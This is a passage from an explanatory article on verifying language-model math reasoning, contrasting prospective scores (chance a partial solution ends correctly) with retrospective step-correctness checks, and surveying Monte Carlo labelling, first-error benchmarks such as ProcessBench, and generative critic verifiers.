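# Prospective and Retrospective Verification of Reasoning, and How to Combine Them in One Score

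## What two questions can a verifier ask about a reasoning path?

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing out a *reasoning path*, the sequence of steps from a problem to a final answer (papers also say "trajectory" or "chain of thought"). These paths often contain mistakes, so researchers build verifiers, programs that score them. *Prospective* verification estimates how likely a path is to end in a correct answer, while *retrospective* verification checks whether the steps already written are correct. The same path can score high on one and low on the other, but since 2025 several research groups have merged the two scores into a single number, whose meaning depends on what went into it.

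### How a model writes a solution and a verifier scores it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how the model picks each token based on the problem and all the tokens so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model never erases earlier tokens, so a mistake in the second line is still there when it writes the third. Because the model draws each token from a probability distribution, it can write a different solution to the same problem on every run.

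People divide this stream of tokens into "steps" by convention. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split a solution at every blank line. Other groups split at markers such as "Step 1", though Pan and colleagues warn that fixed rules like these may miss the places where the model makes its decisions. Under any of these rules, the part of a path written so far is a *prefix*.

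Here is a problem small enough to follow in full. A shirt costs $14.40 after 60% off. What was its original price? The buyer pays 40% of the original price, so the answer is 14.40 / 0.4 = $36. A model might write:

1. A 60% discount leaves 40% of the original price.
2. So 0.4 times the original price is $14.40.
3. The original price is 14.40 / 0.4 = $36.

On another run the same model might write the same first step and then go wrong: "Adding the 60% back gives 14.40 × 1.6 = $23.04." A verifier has to tell the two solutions apart without the answer key. It is usually another language model with extra training, and it scores correctness. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes verifiers from other reward models, which score helpfulness or safety.

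An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives a finished solution one score. Pan and colleagues trace the idea to Cobbe and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021 along with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) defines the ORM's output as the probability that a completion results in a correct answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out that training on this coarse signal can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. According to *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), ORMs also score unfinished solutions too pessimistically, because a later error can hide the correctness of earlier steps.

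A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score to every step. Formally, it differs only slightly from an ORM, which *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes as a trivial PRM that treats the whole path as a single step. The term "PRM" therefore specifies how many scores a path gets but not what they measure, and this omission is the source of most of the confusion in this literature.

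People use the scores in two main ways to find an answer to a problem. The simpler is *best-of-N*: sample N solutions, score each one, and keep the one with the highest score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, across seven benchmarks. On average, at least one of the eight was right for 74.7% of problems, while a majority vote was right for 66.2%. A perfect verifier would have reached 74.7%, but the best PRM of 7 billion parameters that they trained reached only 67.6%.

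The other use is step-by-step search, most often *beam search*. The generating model proposes several candidates for the next step, the verifier scores each resulting prefix, and the search program drops the low scorers and extends the rest. In the shirt problem the candidates after step 1 might be "0.4 times the original price is $14.40" and "adding the 60% back gives $23.04", and the verifier has to rank them before anyone has written a continuation. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) builds this restriction into its model, which computes the score at a marker after each step from the problem and the steps up to that point. Best-of-N imposes no such limit, since the path is already complete. (Both kinds of score also serve as rewards in training, where the model learns to write more of whatever scored well.)

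### The forecast

Take the prefix that consists of the shirt problem and step 1. The prospective question is how likely a model is to arrive at $36 if it carries on from there:

> V(prefix) = P(final answer correct | prefix, completer)

The *completer* is the model that continues the prefix, and each continuation it samples is a *rollout*. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, write the same quantity as an average over the answers that a given generator produces from the prefix. Researchers commonly estimate it by sampling rollouts and counting how many succeed.

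V is undefined until a completer is specified. Suppose that a strong model, continuing from step 1, reaches $36 in 98 of 100 rollouts, while a weaker model, which often adds the 60% back onto the sale price, reaches it in 55. Then 0.98 and 0.55 are both accurate prospective scores of the same step. Step 1 is true, and neither score is evidence of an error in it. The lower score reflects what the weaker model tends to do next.

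The invented numbers also show how V changes along a path. Suppose the weaker model writes the correct equation as its second step in 55 cases out of 100 and always finishes correctly from there, while in the other 45 it adds the 60% back and never recovers. After the second step, V moves from 0.55 to either 1 or 0, but its average over the 100 cases is still 0.55. By the law of total probability, a step never changes V on average if the completer itself writes the step. If a different model writes it, V can rise or fall on average.

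### The check

The retrospective question is whether a given step follows from the problem and the steps before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives a usable criterion: a step is in error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. The retrospective score is then an estimate of whether the step passes:

> R(step t) = P(step t is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

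*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines its step reward this way, as the probability that the step contains no error given the question and the steps so far. The formula does not include a completer, so step 1 of the shirt solution is correct regardless of which completer, if any, continues from it.

Both formulas give a number between 0 and 1, but intermediate values mean different things. V = 0.55 can be exactly right. If 45 of every 100 continuations fail, a better verifier would also report 0.55. R = 0.55 reflects only the verifier's uncertainty, because the step is already right or wrong and an ideal verifier would report 1 or 0. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues draw this distinction when they describe checking a step as deterministic and estimating future success as predictive.

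The retrospective definition is unclear about steps that follow from an earlier error. In the failed shirt solution, the multiplication 14.40 × 1.6 = 23.04 is correct arithmetic, but the step is an error because the shop took 60% off the original price, not the sale price. Suppose the next line reads "So the shirt originally cost $23.04." That line is false, but it follows from the one before it, so it could count as a second mistake or as the first one repeated. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats the correctness of such later steps as ill-defined and labels whole prefixes instead. A prefix is correct until it includes the first error, and incorrect from then on. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise record only where the first error falls. This is why so many tests of retrospective verifiers use *first-error detection*, in which the verifier has to identify the earliest wrong step or report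 that there is none.

Step scores convert directly into an answer to that task. To get the probability that the first error is at step t, Gadetsky and colleagues multiply the product of all earlier steps' scores by one minus the score of step t. If a verifier scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of a first error is 10% at step 1, 18% at step 2 and about 7% at step 3, which leaves about 65% for a solution with no error.

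A prefix that contains an error therefore stays incorrect whatever steps follow, but V can rise again after falling, because a capable completer may discard the bad line and reach $36.

### Where the terms come from, and how other papers use them

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced the contrast between prospective and retrospective verification, on which the definitions above rest, in *Safe*. In their system, a language model restates each step as a theorem in Lean 4, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and a theorem prover then tries to prove it. They call this retrospective because it checks whether each step is correct, and they caption it "Did I get it wrong?" They call PRMs prospective, with the caption "Can I get this right?", because people typically train PRMs to estimate the likelihood of a correct outcome in the future. They also use the term "Q-value",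 which in reinforcement learning means the expected return after taking an action.

Chen and colleagues, writing in the same year, classify PRMs the opposite way. In their account, a PRM supplies "backward supervision" because it scores the steps already generated, but it does not estimate how likely the path is to succeed. They add a "value model" to estimate this, and call its contribution "forward supervision".

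The two papers describe different PRMs. Chen and colleagues mean the PRMs of Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained on human judgements of each step. Liu and colleagues cite and use Math-Shepherd, a PRM whose training labels come from rollouts. Chen and colleagues note that such labels turn a PRM into a type of value model. The architecture can stay the same, so the practical way to tell which score a PRM produces is to look at its training labels.

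A score's name often doesn't show whether it is prospective or retrospective. *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on code generation, uses "correctness score" for the likelihood that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer, which is a prospective score. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, first describes the PRM as judging whether the current step is correct, but for automatic labelling it estimates a step's value as the expected probability of reaching the correct answer. Gadetsky and colleagues warn in a footnote that the literature uses the same name for both kinds of score.

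| Source | Prospective score | Retrospective score |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | prospective score, Q-value, PRM score | retrospective score |
| Chen and colleagues | value, forward supervision | PRM reward, backward supervision |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | value model's estimate | PRM score |
| Pan and colleagues | value-based reward | correctness-based reward |
| *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* | process reward, prefix success probability | (none) |
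| *FunPRM* | correctness score | (none) |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use "retrospective verification" in a sense that fits neither column. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, they score every path twice, once in the normal order and once with the steps reversed, so that later steps can serve as evidence about earlier ones. They call the reversed reading "retrospective", which describes the text available to the verifier when it scores a step rather than what the score estimates. They train their model on the Math-Shepherd data, whose labels reflect each step's potential to lead to a correct answer, so under the definitions above the "retrospective" reading learns a prospective target. They also describe the model of Chen and colleagues as a forward-looking predictor, although half of its training signal consists of judgements on whether each step is correct.

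### What becomes of the forecast at the last step

Once the model has written "The original price is 14.40 / 0.4 = $36", there is nothing left to continue, so V no longer depends on the completer. It is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A verifier without the answer key will still output a fraction, say 0.9, but that fraction now expresses uncertainty about whether the answer already written is correct, as a retrospective score does, rather than how a model's continuations turn out. At the last step, a prospective PRM therefore estimates the same thing as an ORM.

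Zhang, Zheng and colleagues looked at where several public PRMs put their lowest step score, and for four of them it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They take this as a sign that models meant to assess the process have drifted towards assessing the outcome. That is a fair criticism of a retrospective PRM, but much less clearly a fair one of a prospective PRM, because V should reach its minimum of 0 by the last step of any path that ends in a wrong answer. Of those four models, one is Math-Shepherd's own, and two others derive their step rewards from an ORM. A low final score is about what one would expect from such training when the answer looks wrong.

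The retrospective score of the last step still measures only whether dividing 14.40 by 0.4 follows from step 2 and gives 36, not whether the earlier steps are correct. A solution that makes an error in the middle and still arrives at $36 ends with V = 1. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people read correct-answer solutions from their 7-billion-parameter model line by line, a substantial share contained such errors, and the share grew as the problems got harder.

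## How is the chance of reaching a correct answer estimated?

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used estimates of V, made by counting successful rollouts, to label steps without human annotators. Much of the later work changes the labels, the loss function or the amount of sampling, but keeps the paper's definition of a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer.

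### Counting rollouts

Cut the shirt solution after step 1 ("A 60% discount leaves 40% of the original price"). The completer gets the problem and that one step, and writes N continuations, each down to a final answer. A program compares the N answers with the answer key and counts the matches, M. Wang, Li and colleagues turn the count into a *Monte Carlo label* in either of two ways:

> soft label = M / N
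>
> hard label = 1 if M is at least 1, otherwise 0

If five of eight continuations end at $36, the soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1. The program then cuts the solution after step 2 and repeats the process. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program rates a position by playing on from it.

The training data came from 15 solutions per problem, sampled from each of two generators, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Removing duplicates left about 440,000 solutions, and a completer with 7 billion parameters wrote eight rollouts from each step.

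### How far off the labels can be

The soft label is right on average but noisy. Its standard error is √(V(1 − V)/N), or about 0.18 when V = 0.5 and N = 8. The same prefix could therefore easily get a label of 3/8 or 5/8. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at this V would take 100 rollouts per step.

The hard label has a different problem. It equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)^N, so a prefix from which the completer succeeds only one time in ten still gets the top label in about 57% of cases when N = 8. More sampling raises that figure:

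| True V | Hard label is 1, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

With enough rollouts, the hard label no longer reflects how likely success is, only whether it is possible at all.

Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their verdicts with labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer. The hard labels matched their verdicts on 86% of the steps at N = 4 but got worse as N grew, which they attributed to false positives. The soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels, because a language model can learn those by predicting one of two marker tokens ("has potential" or "no potential") without any change to the usual training code. They report that verifiers trained on soft labels did about equally well.

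A later comparison slightly favoured hard labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, trained one PRM on each kind of label, had each PRM pick the best of 16 solutions to every training problem, and fine-tuned the generator on the picks. A Mistral model went from 28.6% on MATH to 30.1% with the soft-label PRM and 32.0% with the hard-label one. A DeepSeek model scored 43.2% and 43.6% respectively, which is hardly a difference. They suggest that hard labels remove some of the sampling noise. That is plausible for the better prefixes, because at V = 0.5 the soft label varies widely from one set of samples to the next, while the hard label is nearly always 1.

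They also propose a label of their own, which lies between the two:

> label = (1/η) × ln(average of e^(ηy) over the rollouts)

Here y is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one. An η near 0 gives the soft label and a very large η gives the hard one. At η = 2, five successes out of eight give 0.80 instead of 0.625. The formula follows from a training objective that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. In the same MATH test, it did slightly better than both alternatives (32.8% and 44.2%).

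### Training a verifier on the labels

The verifier sees the problem and the steps so far, outputs a probability p, and pays the cross-entropy loss

> −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is now the label of the step. Over many similar prefixes, the p that minimises this loss is the average label. A model trained on soft labels therefore approaches V, and because it pools what it learns from thousands of similar prefixes, much of the noise in individual labels evens out. After training it needs neither rollouts nor an answer key. It processes the text once and outputs a score.

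A model that fits hard labels perfectly outputs 1 − (1 − V)^N, the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds, instead of V. The Math-Shepherd PRM, trained with N = 8, would ideally give 0.57 to a prefix with V = 0.1 and more than 0.99 to one with V = 0.5. The formula preserves order, so in principle it doesn't harm rankings, but it squeezes all the promising prefixes into a narrow band near 1. The difference also matters when the output is used as the probability that a single rollout succeeds.

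The PRM was modestly better at selecting solutions than a majority vote or an ORM. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reached 47.0% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 45.4% for the majority vote and 45.3% for the ORM.

### What the labelling requires

Monte Carlo estimation counts correct final answers, so it needs an automatic way to check them, such as an answer key or, for computer programs, a set of tests. Problems without such a check yield no Monte Carlo labels. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build PRMs for problems with images as well as text. They removed all proof problems from the PRM training data and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones so that models could not score by guessing.

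The labelling also takes a lot of computation. A solution with K steps needs K × N rollouts, whereas an ORM needs only the solution itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled about 1.5 million steps for each of their two generators with 16 rollouts per step, or about 24 million rollouts per generator. Wang, Li and colleagues list the computation among their method's limitations, though they still consider it far cheaper than paying people to label the steps.

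### Copying the final verdict to every step

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, do without the extra rollouts. They sample complete solutions, check each final answer, and copy the verdict to every step. All three steps of the solution that ends at $36 get a 1. All steps of the one that ends at $23.04 get a 0, including the perfectly true first step. The model f then minimises the squared error, summed over the steps:

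> Σ (f(prefix) − verdict)²

The 0 on that first step is a valid label if the target is V, even though it looks like a mistake. Other solutions begin with the same step, and the score that minimises the squared error for a prefix is the average verdict of all the solutions that pass through it. If 55 of 100 such solutions end at $36, the best score for step 1 is 0.55. This average is V with the generator as the completer. In effect, each sampled solution serves as one rollout from each of its prefixes.

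Long prefixes rarely recur word for word, so after the first step or two the training set usually holds only one verdict per prefix, and the model has to generalise from similar prefixes. Yu and colleagues concede that the method may need a considerably larger dataset than training on step-by-step judgements does.

They used the model to guide beam search. On GSM8K, with a Llama 2 generator of 7 billion parameters and 20 sampled paths, the search solved 69.0% of problems, against 65.5% for an ORM that picked among 20 finished solutions. With a Mistral generator and 100 paths, both methods solved 84.7%. The gain was larger in Game of 24, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The search solved 78.7% of these puzzles, against 65.3% for the ORM.

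Much of this is probably because a player can subtract two numbers correctly and be left with numbers that cannot make 24. Yu and colleagues labelled steps for whether they were correct and, separately, for whether they were both correct and useful. The two sets of labels agreed on 98.6% of steps in GSM8K but only 56.9% in Game of 24. A forecast adds little when correct steps nearly always lead to the answer. On GSM8K, a PRM trained on step correctness guided the search as well as the forecast did, with 65.9% of the final candidates correct against 65.8% for the forecast.

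*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) copies verdicts in the same way, but to train a verifier that detects first errors, which is a retrospective task. For that task, a 0 on a correct first step is a wrong label. *FreePRM* therefore adds a third output beside "right" and "wrong", a *buffer* probability. During training, the buffer is added at random to the probability of the step's assigned label, so that a doubtful label affects the model less. The last step, where the verdict is most reliable, has no buffer and gets extra weight.

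On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, their model scored an average F1 of 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on erroneous solutions and accuracy on correct ones. In runs on a fifth of the data, the model scored 28.5 without the two corrections and 49.1 with them, so the copied labels alone don't explain its lead over the Math-Shepherd model.

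### Ranking the steps of one path

Cross-entropy compares each step with its own label, independently of the other steps in the path. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) keep the Math-Shepherd data but train their process Q-value model (PQM) to rank the steps instead.

The order follows from the law of total probability. Suppose a completer writes a correct next step 90% of the time, and reaches the correct answer 80% of the time after a correct step but 10% after a wrong one. Before the step, V is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises it to 0.80, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.10. Along a path, V should therefore rise slightly over the correct steps and fall steeply at the first error. Li and Li prove this for an ideal completer, assuming that correct steps mostly follow from correct prefixes and that correct prefixes succeed more often. To check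 the result, they used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal completer, with 32 rollouts per step on 256 solutions. The estimated V was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. The differences in V between steps can also serve as rewards for progress during training.

PQM outputs Q, the log-odds ln(V/(1 − V)), which can be any real number. For each correct step t the loss is

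> −ln [ e^(Q_t) / (Σ e^(Q_i) + Σ e^(Q_w + ζ)) ]

The first sum runs over the correct steps up to and including t, and the second over all the wrong steps. The loss is low only if step t scores higher than the earlier correct steps and exceeds every wrong step by a margin ζ. In theory, V should also fall from one wrong step to the next, but Li and Li leave this out of the loss because every step after the first error in the Math-Shepherd data is labeled wrong without being checked. Including this condition generally made the results worse.

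One of their examples has a sign error in its fourth step. At that step, the score from a PRM trained with cross-entropy fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while PQM's fell from 0.48 to 0.004. In the comparison most favorable to PQM, on MATH500 with 128 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, selection by PQM reached 51.4%, against 39.8% for cross-entropy. That result used a margin of ζ = 2. With the same margin and number of solutions, PQM was slightly behind cross-entropy on the two smaller generators. With ζ = 4, it was ahead on all three, by 2.0, 2.6 and 8.0 points.

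PQM ranks steps more sharply, but there is no reason to expect that a score of 0.48 means success in 48% of cases. Li and Li fix Q at 0 for the bare problem, which corresponds to V = 0.5 however easy or hard the problem is.

### The score belongs to a completer

Wang, Liu and colleagues give an example in which two completers continue from the same prefix. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The prefix correctly derives (x + y)(x − y) = 133 but then wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer solves x + y = 13 and x − y = 10 and ends with fractions. A strong one rejects this factoring because x would not be a whole number, factors 133 correctly as 19 × 7, and reaches the correct answer, 205. If those continuations are typical, the prefix's estimated chance of leading to a correct answer is high with the strong completer and close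 to zero with the weak one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then measured how well each kind of completer reproduces human judgements, on 50 problems from PRM800K, OpenAI's set of steps labelled by people. With eight rollouts and hard labels, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the human label for 78.2% of steps and a 72-billion-parameter model for 83.4%. On the steps where the two models agreed, their label matched the human one 94.1% of the time. They therefore keep only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree. About 5,000 filtered samples were enough to train a competitive PRM, and producing them took 1/45 of the GPU hours needed to label some 300,000 samples in the usual way.

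They describe dependence on the completer as a bias, which is right if the labels are meant to substitute for retrospective scores. But if the labels are meant to estimate V, the filter discards exactly those prefixes whose chances of reaching a correct answer differ most between the two models. The filter is therefore useful for getting cheap substitutes for human step labels, but probably not for guiding a weak generator through a search. In that case the weak generator should write the rollouts, because labels from a strong completer would favour prefixes that the weak one cannot finish.

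The estimate also depends on the completer's training data. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the test questions from the completer's training set, their labels were much further from the human ones, and they concluded that completers should see the questions beforehand. This helps if the goal is to imitate human judgements, but the labels may overestimate the chance of a correct answer from a generator that has not seen the question before.

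### The question or the path

V also depends on the problem. If the generator solves an easy question 85% of the time and a hard one 15% of the time, a verifier can be perfectly calibrated without using the reasoning, by giving 0.85 to every path on the easy question and 0.15 to every path on the hard one. It also does well on a common test, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct path outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. Its AUROC is 0.85 when the two questions are pooled with equally many paths on each. But best-of-N only compares paths within one question, and within either question the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

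He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, tested for this. They sampled 32 paths per question from each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, recorded the model's internal activations about 15% of the way through each path, and used them to train a linear predictor of whether the final answer would be correct. They then measured the predictor's AUROC on new questions, first pooling all paths and then comparing only paths on the same question. The average AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a logic puzzle task. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark kept nearly the same AUROC (0.63 against 0.62, for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on GSM8K).

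So 15% of the way through a path, these predictors had mostly picked up how hard the question was. This doesn't show that trained PRMs are equally insensitive to the path. He and colleagues tested simple predictors on activations, and two paths on the same question may have barely diverged by that point. If the paths' true V is almost the same, even a perfect forecaster could not rank them much better than chance.

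A forecast can reasonably be lower for a harder question, so a good AUROC pooled across questions is not evidence that a verifier can choose between solutions to one problem. A verifier meant for that task can be trained on the comparison itself, as He and colleagues did with pairs of successful and failed paths on the same question at the same stage of the solution. When the resulting scorer chose among 32 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 46.6% of its choices on MATH were correct, compared with 40.0% for a predictor trained on final verdicts without such pairing and applied about 80% of the way through. Some of that gap may be due to position, since the paired scorer used the last stage of each path.

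## How is a step checked as written?

A program can produce Monte Carlo labels by comparing final answers, but a retrospective score requires a judgement of the step itself. Researchers have taken that judgement from human annotators, language models, code that a verifier writes and runs, and logic solvers. These sources differ a good deal in cost, and a pass means something different for each.

### Human labels, and why they stop at the first error

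PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. It has about 800,000 labels on steps that a language model wrote for MATH problems. A positive label means the step is correct and reasonable, and a negative label means it is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral label means the step is ambiguous, such as one that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. In the shirt solution, "60% of 14.40 is 8.64" is true but doesn't help solve the problem, so an annotator might well mark it neutral.

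Anyone who trains a yes-or-no verifier on this data has to decide whether to count a neutral label as correct or incorrect. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted it as correct in *PROCESSBENCH*, which brings the target closer to R.

Lightman and colleagues had annotators label each solution only up to its first error, partly to keep their comparison with outcome supervision fair. A wrong final answer already shows that the solution contains a mistake, so the step labels add only the location of the first one. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a larger information advantage and cost more.

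Zheng and colleagues give a more basic reason. A later step can follow validly from a false line, as happened in the failed shirt solution, and then it is unclear whether to call that step correct.

Labeling in PRM800K stops at the first error, so a verifier trained on it gets no labels for steps that come after an error, and its scores for those steps are extrapolations. This does little harm if the user drops a path at its first error, but it matters if the path's score combines the scores of all its steps.

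### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test first-error detection. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A step counts as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misapplied concept, or if it omits a necessary condition or justification.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and a reference solution to consult. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 95.9% of the fault-free GSM8K solutions. Human labels on hard problems are therefore less certain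 than "ground truth" implies, and the benchmark leaves out the solutions that annotators disagreed on most.

The annotators also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

In the benchmark's F1 score, a is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b the share of fault-free solutions that it passes:

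> F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A verifier that passes everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its ordinary average is 0.5 but its F1 is 0. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passed 96.5% of the fault-free OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 18.9% of the faulty ones, so its ordinary average is 57.7 but its F1 is 31.6.

A verifier that flags step 4 when the first error is in step 3 gets no credit. Some papers use the same data for an easier task. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether a verifier can tell if a solution contains a mistake, so its F1 scores are not comparable with scores for locating the first error.

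### A language model as the judge

The easiest check to set up is to give a model the problem and the solution and ask it to find the first wrong step. This needs no training or answer key. A pass means only that one model, given one prompt, reported no error.

Khalifa and colleagues found several weaknesses when they used reasoning models in this way. A slight change in the instructions could shift F1 by 3 to 4 points. Many responses contained no usable verdict because the model used the wrong format, started solving the problem instead of checking the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. With one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate verdicts mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000.

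The meaning of a pass also depends on the rubric. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides mathematics, labels a step OK if it is correct but redundant, and GOOD if it is correct and shows a sensible direction. A step that corrects an earlier mistake can also be GOOD, which the first-error convention does not allow. The rubric requires the label BAD for any step that would take extensive effort to verify, even if the step is true.

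Judges also replace human annotators in producing training labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model to label the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer a question. On 50 trajectories, the research team's labels matched the model's 84% of the time. A second audit, with a frontier model, measured agreement for each type of step using kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. But low agreement is plausible, since the rubric for these steps asked whether a step supplied new, useful information, and two judges could easily differ on that.

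*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) gets step labels without a judge, from symbolic derivations in which each step lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion. Each label records whether the step is valid given its prefix. These labels are about as reliable as labels can be, but it is unclear whether a verifier trained on such tidy derivations will recognise the looser mistakes in ordinary solutions.

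### Writing a critique before the verdict

Most of the PRMs described so far process a solution once and output a number for each step. A *generative* verifier writes an analysis before giving its verdict. This takes more computation per check but may need far fewer labels.

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if it had the right format, was not too long, and agreed with the human annotators' step labels. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning on these greatly reduced the looping for most models and shortened critiques to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The resulting verifier outperformed a conventional PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels, including on science questions and programming, which neither verifier had been trained on.

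In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) used much more of the same data. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four critiques for each PRM800K case and kept those that agreed with the human label, about 289,000 in all. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these, then trained it further to prefer its own accurate critiques to its inaccurate ones. On ProcessBench, it scored 13 points higher than the Llama model that wrote the critiques. Much of this gain probably came from the human labels, since they determined which critiques the smaller model learned from.

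At test time the verifier can write K critiques of the same step and average its confidence in "Yes":

> R = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, steps so far, critique k)

Three critiques that end with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 give an average score of 0.7. Averaging reduces the effect of chance errors in a single critique, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats in all of them.

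*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds code to the check. For every step, the model writes an analysis and a Python script, a computer runs the script, and the model reads the output before giving its verdict. This helps with arithmetic and algebra. Running the script guarantees that the output is right for that code, but the model still has to choose the right test. For example, the faulty shirt step reads, "Adding the 60% back gives 14.40 × 1.6 = $23.04." A script that recomputes the product confirms the step, but one that applies the 60% discount to $23.04 gets 23.04 × 0.4 = 9.216 instead of 14.40, which exposes the error.

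Zhao and colleagues report that, with several critiques per step, their 1.5-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4o on ProcessBench, and their 7-billion-parameter model outscored a conventional PRM of 72 billion. The form of the verifier is retrospective, but its training labels begin as forecasts. They estimate V before and after a step from rollouts and mark the step correct if

> V after / V before ≥ 0.8

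A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.67, so the step counts as wrong even if every word in it is true. A language model then judges the same steps, and the whole solution is discarded if the two labels conflict on any step. This removes about 51% of the candidates and leaves 23,000 examples. The forecast and the check agree on all of these, so the data can't determine how the trained verifier will treat a step on which they differ.

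She and colleagues give separate accuracies for faulty and fault-free solutions. These are their figures for the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, with the F1 averaged over all four parts in the last column:

| Verifier | Error located (%) | Fault-free passed (%) | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 14.2 | 73.0 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 29.8 | 86.1 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
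| R-PRM, 7B, critiques only | 40.1 | 75.5 | 52.3 | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, 7B, after preference training | 55.5 | 65.6 | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as judge | 27.4 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 45.2 | 65.6 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini as judge | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

A second round of preference training raised R-PRM's average to 74.1. All these scores date from 2024 and 2025, and the judges are several generations behind the models of 2026, so the table is more useful for seeing how the two accuracies relate than for seeing how well a judge can do now. For example, preference training made R-PRM better at finding errors but also made it reject more sound solutions.

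The two accuracies also give a lower bound on the share of passed solutions that are fault-free. Suppose half of a batch of Omni-MATH solutions are faulty. R-PRM passes 65.6% of the fault-free ones. It correctly identifies the faulty step in 55.5% of the others, so it can pass at most 44.5% of those. So at least 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.445), or about 60%, of the solutions it passes are fault-free. The same calculation gives at least 78% for o1-mini, compared with 50% without a verifier.

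### Translating the step for a solver

A logic solver is a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from a set of assertions. Its answer does not depend on the wording of a prompt, but it only accepts input in a formal language, so a person or program has to translate the step first.

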